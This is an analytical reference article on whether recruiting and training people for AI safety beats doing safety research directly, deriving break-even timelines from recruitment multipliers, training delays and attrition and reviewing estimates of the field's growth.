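# Compounding growth models of AI safety field-building and the timelines on which they pay off

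## The choice between doing safety work now and recruiting others to do it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research, such as experiments on whether a model will deceive its testers, and policy work, such as drafting rules for the companies that build the models. The field is young and still small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people working in it full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

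Someone who wants to reduce risk from AI can do direct work or field-building. Direct work is research, engineering or policy work that itself reduces the risk. Field-building is recruiting, training, mentoring and organising people so that more of them do direct work later. For example, the MATS fellowship places newcomers with experienced mentors, BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and student groups at universities such as Harvard introduce undergraduates to the subject. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that the field-building team at the funder Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. Bergal, who works on that team, thinks many of the people now taking research and policy jobs at the larger safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining field-building ones.

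A researcher with a free year could spend it on experiments, perhaps testing whether one model can detect that another is hiding something, and have results by the end. Or she could run a training programme, where she would read applications, find mentors, teach and follow up with people who stop responding, and finish the year with no results of her own. But if the programme produces one equally good researcher who would otherwise have gone into finance, she has traded a year of her own work for all the years of safety work that person goes on to do. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends first on how many such years there will be.

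That number depends on when transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more concrete tests is whether AI can do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. A timeline, T, is the number of years until transformative AI arrives. When comparing direct work with field-building, we treat T as a deadline and give no value to safety work that humans do after it. The reason, given in *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, is that once AI can do nearly every remote job, AI systems will be doing the safety research, if humans still control them at all. This convention is crude, since some human work, such as negotiating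 treaties, might still matter after T, but we need some cut-off to define "too late".

### One recruit against the rest of a career

*The haste consideration* (Wage, 2012) made an early case for recruiting that was unrelated to AI. It was written for people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their careers and money. Wage assumed that most people, if they went about it strategically, could in less than two years persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to join, and that this recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.

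Wage then compared two worlds. In one, you do nothing altruistic for two years and spend the rest of your life improving the world as much as you can. In the other, you spend the two years recruiting, bring in one person at least as effective as you, and never do anything altruistic again. From then on, your recruit does at least as much good as you would have done in the first world, so two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as everything you would have done afterward.

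People objected that in the first world you might go on to recruit ten others. Wage answered that the recruit in the second world would then, by definition, do something at least as good as recruiting ten others. This is correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the first premise, because the equal you find has to match you at everything that matters, including finding further equals. A good researcher may well meet a student within two years who runs experiments as well as she does, but a student who also has her judgement and persistence, and who will train others in turn, is much rarer.

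The second premise is harder to check than it looks. Bergal collected accounts from people now working on AI risk. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. That sounds like Wage's ideal recruit. But Nanda's list of influences includes a work of online fiction, a summer programme, a university group, a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, and it isn't clear which of the people behind these should get the career to their credit. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants for work on AI governance, guessed that being around a group at Oxford had sped things up by perhaps six months. Six months is worth having, but it is not a career. (How much it is worth also depends on the deadline. With forty years to go it hardly shows, and with three years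 to go it is a sixth of all the work a person will ever do.)

80,000 Hours deals with this by crediting BlueDot with a fraction of each career. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to end up there, BlueDot has in effect produced about 100 careers with a team of seven. The 10% is an assumption, though, and the result is proportional to it. At 2%, the courses would account for 20 careers, or a little over half a career per staff member per year over the roughly five years since BlueDot began in 2021. That is still close to the rate at which Wage thought an ordinary committed person could recruit. The 2% calculation is not 80,000 Hours' own. It assumes that the team always had seven members and that the recruits are the equals of the staff, and nobody has shown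 the second of these.

Neither premise depends on how long the recruit's career will be, but the conclusion people draw, that two years of recruiting beat two years of direct work, requires a long career. Wage's two worlds leave out the obvious alternative of spending the first two years on direct work, an omission that is harmless over a forty-year career.

Wage does not compare recruiting with doing direct work throughout, but the comparison is easy to add. Suppose the researcher has T years left. She can do direct work for all of them, or recruit for two years and then do direct work alongside her recruit. Her own work from the third year on is the same under both plans, so the comparison is between two years of her work and T − 2 years of the recruit's. Recruiting wins by 38 years to 2 if she has 40 years left, by 8 to 2 if she has ten, and by 3 to 2 if she has five. The plans tie at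 four years, and direct work wins by 2 to 1 at three. Wage's claim that two years of recruiting match the rest of a career still holds in a sense with three years left, but only one year of her career remains after recruiting.

The calculation overstates the value of recruiting when time is short, because it leaves out the time a newcomer takes to become fully productive and the chance that they quit. It understates the value when time is long, because it also leaves out anyone the newcomer may recruit.

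Bergal calls the current version of the argument the multiplier effect. Bergal argues that you can almost double your lifetime impact if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life, rather than spending that time on direct work yourself. Bergal acknowledges that this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you. But your impact almost doubles only if the persuading takes a small part of the time that remains, which people with short timelines deny.

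### Recruitment as a rate of return

Wage's conclusion implies that the value of your remaining career halves every two years. Suppose the rest of your career, starting today, is worth V. If the next two years are worth as much as everything after them, then everything after them is worth V/2. The same reasoning applies two years from now, so what comes after that is worth V/4. This is equivalent to altruistic effort earning interest and doubling every two years.

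Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, turned this into a formula. If it takes N years to create another person like yourself, the yearly rate of return r on recruiting satisfies

(1 + r)^N = 2

so that r = 2^(1/N) − 1. Wage's two years give √2 − 1, or 41% a year. The rate falls quickly as recruiting gets slower (the table is worked out from Tomasik's formula):

| Years to recruit one equal (N) | Yearly rate of return (r) |
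|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |

The rate in the bottom row is about what Tomasik assumes the stock market returns after inflation. By this measure, someone who needs ten years to recruit an equal could do roughly as well by putting money in an index fund and hiring people later.

At 41% annual growth, one year of work now is worth 32 years of work a decade from now. This is a much stronger claim than Wage's original comparison, which requires only one successful recruitment. The 32-year figure requires every recruit to keep recruiting at the same pace for ten years, with nobody leaving and no shortage of people to approach. Tomasik doubts that growth can stay exponential for long, because movements saturate.

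The formula also has no end date. The rate describes how fast the number of committed people grows, but a committed person who only recruits has not yet made any AI system safer. Tomasik observed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) limits how long activism can have much effect. If the first such systems lock in the values they start with, shaping those values matters a great deal beforehand and hardly at all afterwards. Even if people knew when AGI would arrive, they could not work out from the growth rate alone when to switch from recruiting to safety work.

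### Why the same hour is worth more at one time than another

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when work to reduce risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss is most valuable. Ord expected this work to take decades, a period over which an hour of labour can be worth far more at one date than at another. Ord found one main reason to wait and several reasons to start early.

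The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be most useful. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the biggest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers were going to solve her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Her choice was reasonable at the time, but she could have made a better one later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

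However, some kinds of labour are worth more the sooner they come. One is what Ord calls course setting. A movement that is training the wrong specialists gains more from finding out in its second year than in its twentieth. Another is self-improvement. A degree taken at 22 can be useful for more years than one taken at 50, and an organisation that lowers its own risk of collapse early is safer for longer. A third is growth, which uses labour now to have more labour later. Ord's main example is movement building, since a movement can grow by double-digit percentages a year until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. The last is work with serial depth, whose stages must follow one another, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one, and noted that the examples in the business literature run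 to a couple of years at most.

Ord advised people to put more of their effort over the next decade into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave more of the direct work on specific risks for later decades. Advice to individuals would change over time, from helping the movement grow, to building up flexible resources such as money and influence, to doing specialist technical work. Ord allowed for some early research because it can show whether a risk is real and gives the subject academic standing, and because a movement that offered only abstractions would struggle to keep its members.

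Growth also gets around nearsightedness, at least in principle, because people can change what they work on. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a post written nine years after Wage's, argues that in practice recruits' habits and attitudes become fixed, so they do not follow when leaders move to better priorities. A commenter replied with an invented example in which one year of recruiting in 2015 yields two years of other people's work on cause P. By 2020 you have decided that cause Q is ten times more valuable, but only a quarter of your recruits have moved to it with you. Their half a year of work on Q is worth five years on P, so recruiting has beaten direct work by five to one, rather than the two to one you expected. The example shows that recruiting can still be the better choice when most recruits do not change causes. Someone replied that they were still unconvinced,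 partly because people who spend their time recruiting become more fixed in their own views and have less time to think.

Ord's advice assumed that 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk from AI. Ord inferred this from a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. A subgroup of leading AI researchers gave 2050. Ord wrote that an extra hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred later hours. Annual growth of 20% for 25 years is consistent with this, since it multiplies a starting number by about 95. Over five years, the same growth rate multiplies it by only about 2.5.

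Twelve of those years have now passed, and in many forecasts the time remaining has shrunk by much more than twelve years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Ord's estimates are later. The summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, describes transformative AI as likely a decade away, and Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives a median of 2038 with a very wide spread.

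The case for growing the field first is weaker if advanced AI arrives sooner. Recruits have less time to multiply, and nearsightedness is less of a problem because researchers working close to the event can see what they are dealing with. Someone who accepts all of Ord's 2014 reasoning and the forecast by Lifland and colleagues should therefore mostly do direct work now, though the question is still open on Ord's own dates.

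### Whether it is a pyramid scheme

*Now What*, an essay on how newcomers try to build the AI safety field, calls the idea that you double your impact by bringing in two people like yourself the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" (EA is effective altruism). The essay grants that more people would be good but objects that if everyone recruited, nobody would be left to do the direct work.

Ord answered the objection that movement-building resembles a pyramid scheme in a comment on Wage's post, which Tomasik's essay quotes at length. In a pyramid scheme, each level takes its benefits from the level below, and the last people to join lose out because the population is finite. A movement's members don't pass private benefits upwards. They work together, and some spend part of their time finding others. Ord compared this to Google's founders, who were right to stop coding for a while to hire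 people to code, and then to hire people who could hire. He thought it was fairly uncontroversial that, near the start of a movement, building it could easily be the most important thing to do.

The reply answers the accusation of fraud, but Ord partly conceded the worry about direct work. He accepted that people who only recruit other recruiters would not produce much sustained growth, even if they promised to do direct work later, and that an organisation would persuade far more people if it spent a large part of its time, maybe half, on direct work. Direct work therefore helps attract recruits, and a researcher who spends her year on experiments is also doing a little field-building, whether or not she means to. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about academics, who can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students.

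The field is in no danger of everyone recruiting at once. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for everything else. A person choosing today would be adding to a field that already leans heavily towards research.

The objection is right only about timing. Recruiting people who go on to recruit others is useful only if it leads to direct safety work before transformative AI arrives. If the newest members are still taking their introductory course by then, neither they nor the year someone spent recruiting them will have contributed anything.

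### The quantities that settle it

Nearly all of the disagreement so far is about the values of a few numbers. The recruitment multiplier, m, is the number of researchers, equal in ability to the recruiter, who join because of one full-time year of field-building. Wage's claim of recruiting one equal in under two years puts m a little above 0.5. This definition excludes people who would have joined anyway, which makes a large difference, as the BlueDot figures show.

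The training delay, L, is the number of years between recruitment and useful direct work. Wage left it out. A reply in the discussion under Bergal's post estimates it at under a year in many cases, even for some university students. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by an organiser at the University of Chicago, gives three years or more for going from complete beginner to a job at an organisation that does good research. Both estimates can be right because they describe people with different starting points, but on a five-year timeline the difference between them is most of the time available.

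The attrition rate, a, is the share of researchers who leave the field each year. Tomasik warned that people grow less idealistic with age and underestimate how much they will change. This applies equally to recruits and recruiters.

Returns to extra people also diminish. The thousandth researcher probably adds less than the tenth did, so a recruit who joins a crowded field may have less effect than an equally able researcher who joined earlier.

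Field-building has to pay off within the timeline, T. For any given multiplier, delay, attrition rate and level of crowding, there is a break-even timeline, T*, at which a year of field-building and a year of direct work are worth the same. A higher multiplier shortens T*, while more delay, attrition or crowding lengthens it.

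## The shortest timeline on which recruitment pays

The break-even calculations below are this reference's own. Their illustrative base case assumes a recruitment multiplier of 0.5, a training delay of one year and an attrition rate of 0.1. The multiplier comes from Wage's figure of two years per recruit, and the other two values are round numbers.

### Paying back one year of work

Start with recruits who never quit. Count a year of direct work as 1, and treat a year's effort of either kind as if it all happened at time zero. A year of field-building then brings in m researchers, who train for L years and work until the deadline. Between them they do m(T − L) years of direct work. Field-building breaks even when this equals the one year that the recruiter gave up, which happens at

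T* = L + 1/m

In the base case, the shortest timeline is 1 + 1/0.5, or three years. The multiplier of 0.5 is an average, so it describes someone who finds one researcher as good as themselves every two years. Training takes one year, and half a researcher then needs two years to do one year's worth of work.

The term 1/m is the time it takes a recruiter to replace herself. The break-even timeline is therefore roughly that time plus the time her replacement needs to train, a sum most people can estimate for themselves without algebra.

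The formula leaves out the time spent recruiting. With no training delay (L = 0), it gives two years, while the earlier comparison based on Wage's example, which also had no training delay, gave a tie at four. The difference is the two years the recruiter spends recruiting, since the recruit arrives only at the end of them. A real year of recruiting therefore adds about six months to the formula's result if recruits arrive evenly through the year, or a full year if they all arrive at the end.

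Recruits do quit, of course. If they leave at a continuous rate a, a share e^(−at) of them is still working t years after finishing training. Adding up the work of those who remain, from the end of training to the deadline, gives

m(1 − e^(−a(T−L)))/a

Setting this equal to 1 and solving for T gives

T* = L + (1/a)·ln(1/(1 − a/m))

In the base case a/m is 0.2, and the natural logarithm of 1/0.8 is 0.223. Dividing by the attrition rate of 0.1 gives 2.23 years, and adding the training year makes T* about 3.2 years. About 9.5% of the remaining recruits leave each year, but this attrition raises the threshold by less than three months.

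The second formula has no solution if m is less than or equal to a. The average recruit stays for 1/a years, so a year of recruiting can produce at most m/a years of direct work, however late transformative AI arrives. In the base case, that limit is five years. If m is less than or equal to a, the limit is one year or less, and the recruits' work never makes up for the year spent finding them.

The ceiling substantially lowers the usual estimates. Putz, who asked for the best case against making talented people community builders, first set out the case in favour. One year of community building attracts one person as good as you, who then has a 40-year career, so one year invested returns 40. With the same multiplier of 1, but the base case's delay and attrition, the year returns 9.8 years. That is still an excellent return, but it is about three quarters lower, and nearly all of the reduction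 is because recruits leave.

80,000 Hours writes that an hour of field-building may enable many hours of direct work. In the base case, if recruits never recruit anyone, an hour enables 1.6 hours on a five-year timeline and at most five hours on any timeline.

### How far the multiplier moves the threshold

The next table varies m and keeps the other base-case values.

| Multiplier (m) | Years to recruit one equal | T* without attrition | T* with a = 0.1 | Ceiling on the yield (m/a) |
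|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 10 years of work |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.0 years | 6.1 years | 2.5 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 7.7 years | 12.0 years | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11.0 years | never | 1 |

Halving the multiplier from 1 to 0.5 adds a little over a year to T*. Halving it again adds almost three years, and the much smaller step from 0.25 to 0.15 adds nearly six. A slow recruiter takes longer to break even, and more of her recruits leave in the meantime. At m = 0.15 the threshold is about twelve years, roughly the time until Ord's median date of 2038. In the last row, the recruits' total work approaches one year but never reaches it.

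The last row also shows that recruiting can be a poor choice despite a positive growth rate. Tomasik's formula gives a growth rate of 7% a year for someone who needs ten years to recruit an equal. But if a tenth of recruits leave each year, that person would do better not to recruit at all, even with a century to go.

Because m counts researchers equal in ability to the recruiter, two people who run the same programme can have different thresholds. Suppose a programme produces one competent researcher for every two years of an organiser's time. An organiser who is about as good at research as the graduates has an m of 0.5 and breaks even at a T* of 3.2 years. For an organiser who is twice as good, each graduate counts as half a researcher, so m is 0.25 and T* is 6.1 years. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* makes the quality of your own direct work one of the two premises of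 the multiplier argument, and m accounts for that quality here. The best researchers therefore have a reason to stay in research even on timelines that favour recruitment for most of their colleagues.

Recruits who work on the wrong thing have the same effect. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that great founders and field-builders multiply the talent working on AI safety. One commenter replied that such multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because people switch to easier problems that turn out to be useless. If that happens to half of an otherwise typical group of recruits, T* again goes from 3.2 to 6.1 years. The commenter thinks it has happened to most of the MATS fellowship's research, which would raise T* much further. The essay's author disagrees about the quality of that research, which the formula can't determine.

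Direct work also attracts some recruits by itself, and these have to be subtracted from field-building's gain. A commenter on Ord's 2014 essay pointed out that interesting research attracts people who care about the research, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. If a year of direct work brings in 0.1 researchers, the net gain from a year of field-building falls from 0.5 researchers to 0.4, and the threshold rises to 3.9 years.

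### Attrition and the training delay

Varying attrition, with m back at 0.5 and L at one year, gives a flatter table until the last row:

| Attrition rate (a) | Average stay after training | T* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | until the deadline | 3.0 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | never |

Tomasik suggests discounting your own future years by the chance that you will have become disillusioned by then. The attrition rate applies the same kind of discount to the recruits' years. The recruiter's own later years are the same whichever option she picks, so they drop out of the comparison. A discount of 10% or 20% a year only slightly reduces a benefit that arrives within two or three years. For small values of a, attrition adds about a/(2m²) years to the threshold, or 0.2 years in the base case, so halving the multiplier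 roughly quadruples the time added by the same attrition.

At a = 0.5, recruitment adds half a recruit, and recruits stay for two years on average. Their work therefore adds up to exactly one year, but it reaches that total only after the last of them has left.

Each extra year of training raises T* by one year. With the base-case multiplier, cutting the training delay to six months lowers T* to 2.7 years, and removing it leaves 2.2, because half a researcher needs that long to do a year of work. Fast training therefore makes recruitment worthwhile on a three-year timeline. The reply under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that put the delay at under a year in many cases concludes that most capacity-building looks very good even on very short timelines, which is too strong for a recruiter with this multiplier. To break even in two years with six months of training, the recruiter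 would need a multiplier of about 0.72, or one recruit as productive as the recruiter every 17 months.

Slow training has a larger effect. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined a new local AI safety group. The organisers take two years to develop good programmes and two more to scale up, and then run the group for five. Members need five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of effective research, so full payoff takes 19 years. The threshold, T*, comes much sooner. With a five-year training delay and the other base-case values, it is 7.2 years from the date of recruitment, though the years spent developing the programmes would add to that.

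Thomas Woodside commented under Leong's post that if AGI is five years away, movement building among undergraduates will not matter at all. This is right for students who need five years of training, because recruitment yields nothing when the timeline T is no longer than the training delay L. Woodside added that outreach to technology executives, policymakers and established machine learning researchers would follow a different schedule. A recruit who is already an expert may need only a few months of training, and could then work for more than four years before AGI on the same timeline.

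Recruitment can't help if training ends after the deadline, however large the multiplier. If the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is taken as the deadline, about a year remains at most, and recruits who need a year to train would finish just as the deadline arrives.

### When the recruits recruit others

So far each recruit does direct work and nothing else. Suppose instead that they spend a share s of their time recruiting, that they are as good at it as the person who recruited them, and that their own recruits do the same. Each member of the line then brings in s·m new people a year, and members leave at rate a. The line grows at the net rate

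r = s·m − a

It starts with m people when the first recruits finish training. Since only the share 1 − s of everyone's time goes to direct work, the total by the deadline is

m(1 − s)(e^(r(T−L)) − 1)/r

With s at 0.4, the base case gives r = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1, or growth of about 10.5% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, a related movement, at 10–25% a year, so the base case is at the slow end of that range. It is far below the 41% that Tomasik's formula gives for Wage's two years with the same multiplier, because the formula assumes that everyone recruits full time and nobody leaves. At the base case's rate, a year of work now is worth 2.7 years of work a decade later. At 41%, it would be worth 32.

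Compounding raises the break-even timeline, T*, from 3.2 to about 3.9 years, because the recruits give up 40% of their direct work immediately and the people they bring in need time to make up for it. Even if newcomers needed no training, recruiting would increase total work only if a recruit had more than 2.2 years left. On a 3.2-year timeline, she finishes training with 2.2 years left, so every hour she spends recruiting reduces the total.

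Compounding overtakes a single generation at about 6.1 years, when each has produced two years of direct work. After that the two separate quickly:

| Timeline (T) | Direct work from one generation of recruits | Direct work with compounding (s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 3 years | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 20 years | 4.3 | 17 |
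| 30 years | 4.7 | 52 |

The first generation of recruits therefore determines the shortest timeline on which recruitment is worthwhile, while compounding affects how much is gained on longer timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI in four years can ignore exponential growth and ask how quickly she can find and train one good person. On a 20-year timeline, three quarters of the gain depends on whether that person trains others.

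Compounding also cannot make recruitment worthwhile if the recruiter's multiplier is at or below the attrition rate. The line then shrinks however much its members recruit. Its total output over unlimited time is m(1 − s)/(a − s·m), which exceeds 1 only if m is greater than a, whatever the value of s. The same condition applies to a single generation.

The threshold depends only slightly on the share s. It is 3.9 years at s = 0.4 and 4.1 years at s = 0.5, which is roughly the split Ord suggested for an organisation. The yield on a 20-year timeline changes much more, from 17 years of work at s = 0.4 to 27 at s = 0.5. At s = 0.2, recruitment only just replaces the people who leave, and the 20-year yield is 7.6 years of work.

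Changing attrition shows the same pattern more sharply. Doubling it to 0.2, with s at 0.4, raises the compounding threshold only from 3.9 to 4.3 years but cuts the 20-year yield from 17 to 5.7. Halving the multiplier to 0.25 lowers that yield to 2.9. The net growth rate is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either one has a very large effect on the 20-year yield. Claims that field-building is worth many times as much as direct work are therefore much less secure than the claim that it breaks even within a few years.

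Ord's estimate that one early hour yields a hundred later hours is of the less secure kind. In the base case, a hundredfold return takes about 36 years. Over the 25 to 35 years Ord had in mind in 2014, the same inputs give returns of 30 to 87 times, so his estimate was only somewhat more optimistic than the base case.

Real movements have grown much faster. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord recalls starting Giving What We Can with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities. It has grown from two people to more than 10,000 in 17 years, or about 65% a year, and Ord reckons the members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But Giving What We Can is one of the movement's best-known successes, so it is a poor guide to what the next organiser should expect. Pledging part of an income is also easier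 than changing careers and learning to do research.

### How the threshold compares with published estimates

Published comparisons of recruiting with direct work tend to give either a multiplier with no deadline or a conclusion about short timelines with no calculation. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021) formally models how a movement should divide its efforts in the long run. It finds that a patient movement able to hire outsiders will generally want its own members to do direct work or movement building, rather than take well-paid jobs in order to donate. Because the model has no end date, it cannot be used to derive a break-even timeline or to decide what a movement with five years left should do.

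*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) has a worked example with no deadline either, but one is easy to add. In the example, a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and will eventually level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits move the whole growth curve forward by a day. This adds a day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, about 250 years of labour in total, so each recruit is worth around 25 years of direct work. That figure would be 2.5 years if the movement levelled off at 20,000 people, and 2,500 years if it reached ten million.

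With a deadline, only the movement's size by then matters, not its eventual size. If it keeps gaining ten people a day for five years, it will add 18,250 people. A day's work from all of them is 50 years of labour, or five years for each of the ten recruits. This equals the length of the timeline, as in the first formula above with no training delay. Cotton-Barratt's 25 years is also about how long the movement would take to reach 100,000 people at ten a day. A movement whose growth speeds up would do better, but the figure of 2,500 years still depends on a movement of millions that may not exist before the deadline.

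*Broad Timelines* comes closest to a published threshold. Ord lists building a movement and training promising students in AI safety or AI governance among the projects that take years to pay off. He writes that shorter-term options will beat most of these projects if you consider only your impact over the next three years. That is close to the 3.2-year turning point, but the agreement is loose because he gives no calculation and his list also includes writing books and completing PhDs.

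*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It notes that researchers can mentor new researchers if there is more time, and judges outreach to high school and college students much less valuable on the 2027 timeline than on the other two. When Forethought published the note in January 2026, the dates were about two, ten and 20 years away. In the base case with compounding, a year of recruiting produces 0.3, 4.4 and 17 years of direct work on those timelines, so it is worth about 14 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one. Many students would need more than a year of training, which would make the ratio larger.

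### What the formulas take for granted

Both formulas rest on simplifications that later sections relax:

- Everyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. In practice a recruiter has to weigh the chance that it comes before T* against the larger gains if it comes long after.
- The next researcher adds as much as the last one did. If the field is getting crowded, a year of work by a future recruit is worth less than a year of work now, and T* is longer.
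- Recruiting stays equally easy as the movement grows. This matters little for a three-year payback and a great deal for the 20-year figures.
- Only the first generation needs training. The compounding formula lets later recruits work and recruit from the day they join, with no shortage of mentors, so it overstates growth.
- People leave at a constant rate, and nobody quits during training.
- AI tools do not change how much a researcher can do in a year, or how long a newcomer takes to learn.
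- The multiplier counts only people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. If half of a recruiter's apparent successes would have joined anyway, an apparent multiplier of 0.5 is really 0.25, and the break-even timeline is 6.1 years instead of 3.2.

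## How much of the field's growth its own recruiters cause

The AI safety field has grown fast, but its growth is not a reliable measure of the recruitment multiplier. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed public count. It lists 67 active organisations doing technical work and uses their team pages, LinkedIn and research output to estimate that they had 604 full-time equivalents working on safety. Another 49 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy had about 500, for a total of roughly 1,100, compared with 400 in McAleese's 2022 count.

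An exponential curve fitted the technical side best, with organisations growing by 24% a year and staff by 21%, while a straight line fitted the non-technical side well. McAleese puts non-technical growth at about 30% a year, but a straight line has no fixed percentage rate. A line that rises from zero in 2010 to 500 people in 2025 adds 33 people a year, which is a third of the total in 2013 and about 7% of the total in 2025.

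The staff curves mostly track when people founded organisations, because McAleese had no staff numbers for past years and gave each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind dates from 2010 and has 30 safety researchers in the dataset, so the model counts 30 there in 2010. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 researchers in the field that year, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. Growth from 30 people to 604 in ten years is 35% a year, so the true rate may well be above 21%. The 2025 total is probably too low as well. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and guessed from this that the 2025 count misses between a third and a half of the field.

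Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The guess is meant only to give the order of magnitude, which is about right.

### Two fields with the same growth curve

Even a perfect headcount would not show whether recruits bring in more recruits. If N people work in a field, its growth is

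dN/dt = rN + F

Here r is the net growth rate, as before, and F is outside inflow, meaning the people who join each year because of news, money or public interest and would have come without a recruiter. An extra recruit raises N by one, so she affects later growth only through the term rN.

Two hypothetical fields each start with 1,000 people and grow by 21% a year, while a tenth of their members leave annually. Each therefore needs newcomers equal to about 29% of its membership every year. In the first field, members recruit all the newcomers, so F is zero and r is 0.19. In the second, nobody recruits, and more people join each year because news coverage of AI keeps increasing, so r is −0.1, which reflects only attrition. Both fields reach 6,700 people after ten years.

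Each field now gains one trained person. With the base-case multiplier of 0.5, members of the first field must spend 58% of their time recruiting to sustain its growth, which leaves 42% for direct work.

| Years after training ends | Size of either field | Direct work added, members recruit | Direct work added, outside inflow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,600 people | 3.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 6,700 | 13 | 6.3 |
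| 20 | 45,000 | 97 | 8.6 |

Over five years, the extra person is worth slightly more in the field where nobody recruits, because she spends all her time on direct work. Over 20 years, she is worth eleven times as much in the field where people recruit.

If the field's recruiting only just replaced the people who left, a constant inflow from outside would produce linear growth like that of the non-technical field. I wouldn't rely on this inference, though, because the data mostly record foundings and the non-technical field's growth sped up around 2023.

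Outside inflow is large at the moment. Kairos (2026), which supports student groups and runs the research training programme SPAR, received 2,400 applications for one round of SPAR and 6,000 for a round six months later. Many applicants cited recent events, such as the news about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones rose too.

Recruiters did not cause this wave, but they influence how many of the 6,000 become researchers. Someone who reads about a frightening model, applies to SPAR and then finds a job may have needed both the news and the programme. A wave of interest can raise or lower m, because it makes people easier to persuade but also means that more of them would have come anyway.

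### What people in the field credit

80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to public interest in AI but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without field-building. Its main evidence is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to list, without prompts, the four most important influences on their career path.

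Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. They named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism conferences (12%). Six individual writers, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, received 101 mentions between them, while MATS, now one of the best-known programmes, received six.

Bergal acknowledges the survey's biases. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. People answering a funder's survey may also have had that funder's grantees in mind, and the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. The survey also reached people who had stayed or looked promising, so it missed anyone put off by a university group.

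It is also hard to count recruits from reports of what influenced them. Adam Kaufman, who works at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that Harvard's AI safety group was probably fairly counterfactual for him. He said the same about the role of a hot tub conversation with Redwood's chief executive in getting him his current job, and he called an internship there necessary. All three claims can be true, but if the student group, the chief executive and the internship programme each counted Kaufman as a recruit, their combined total would be three recruits instead of one.

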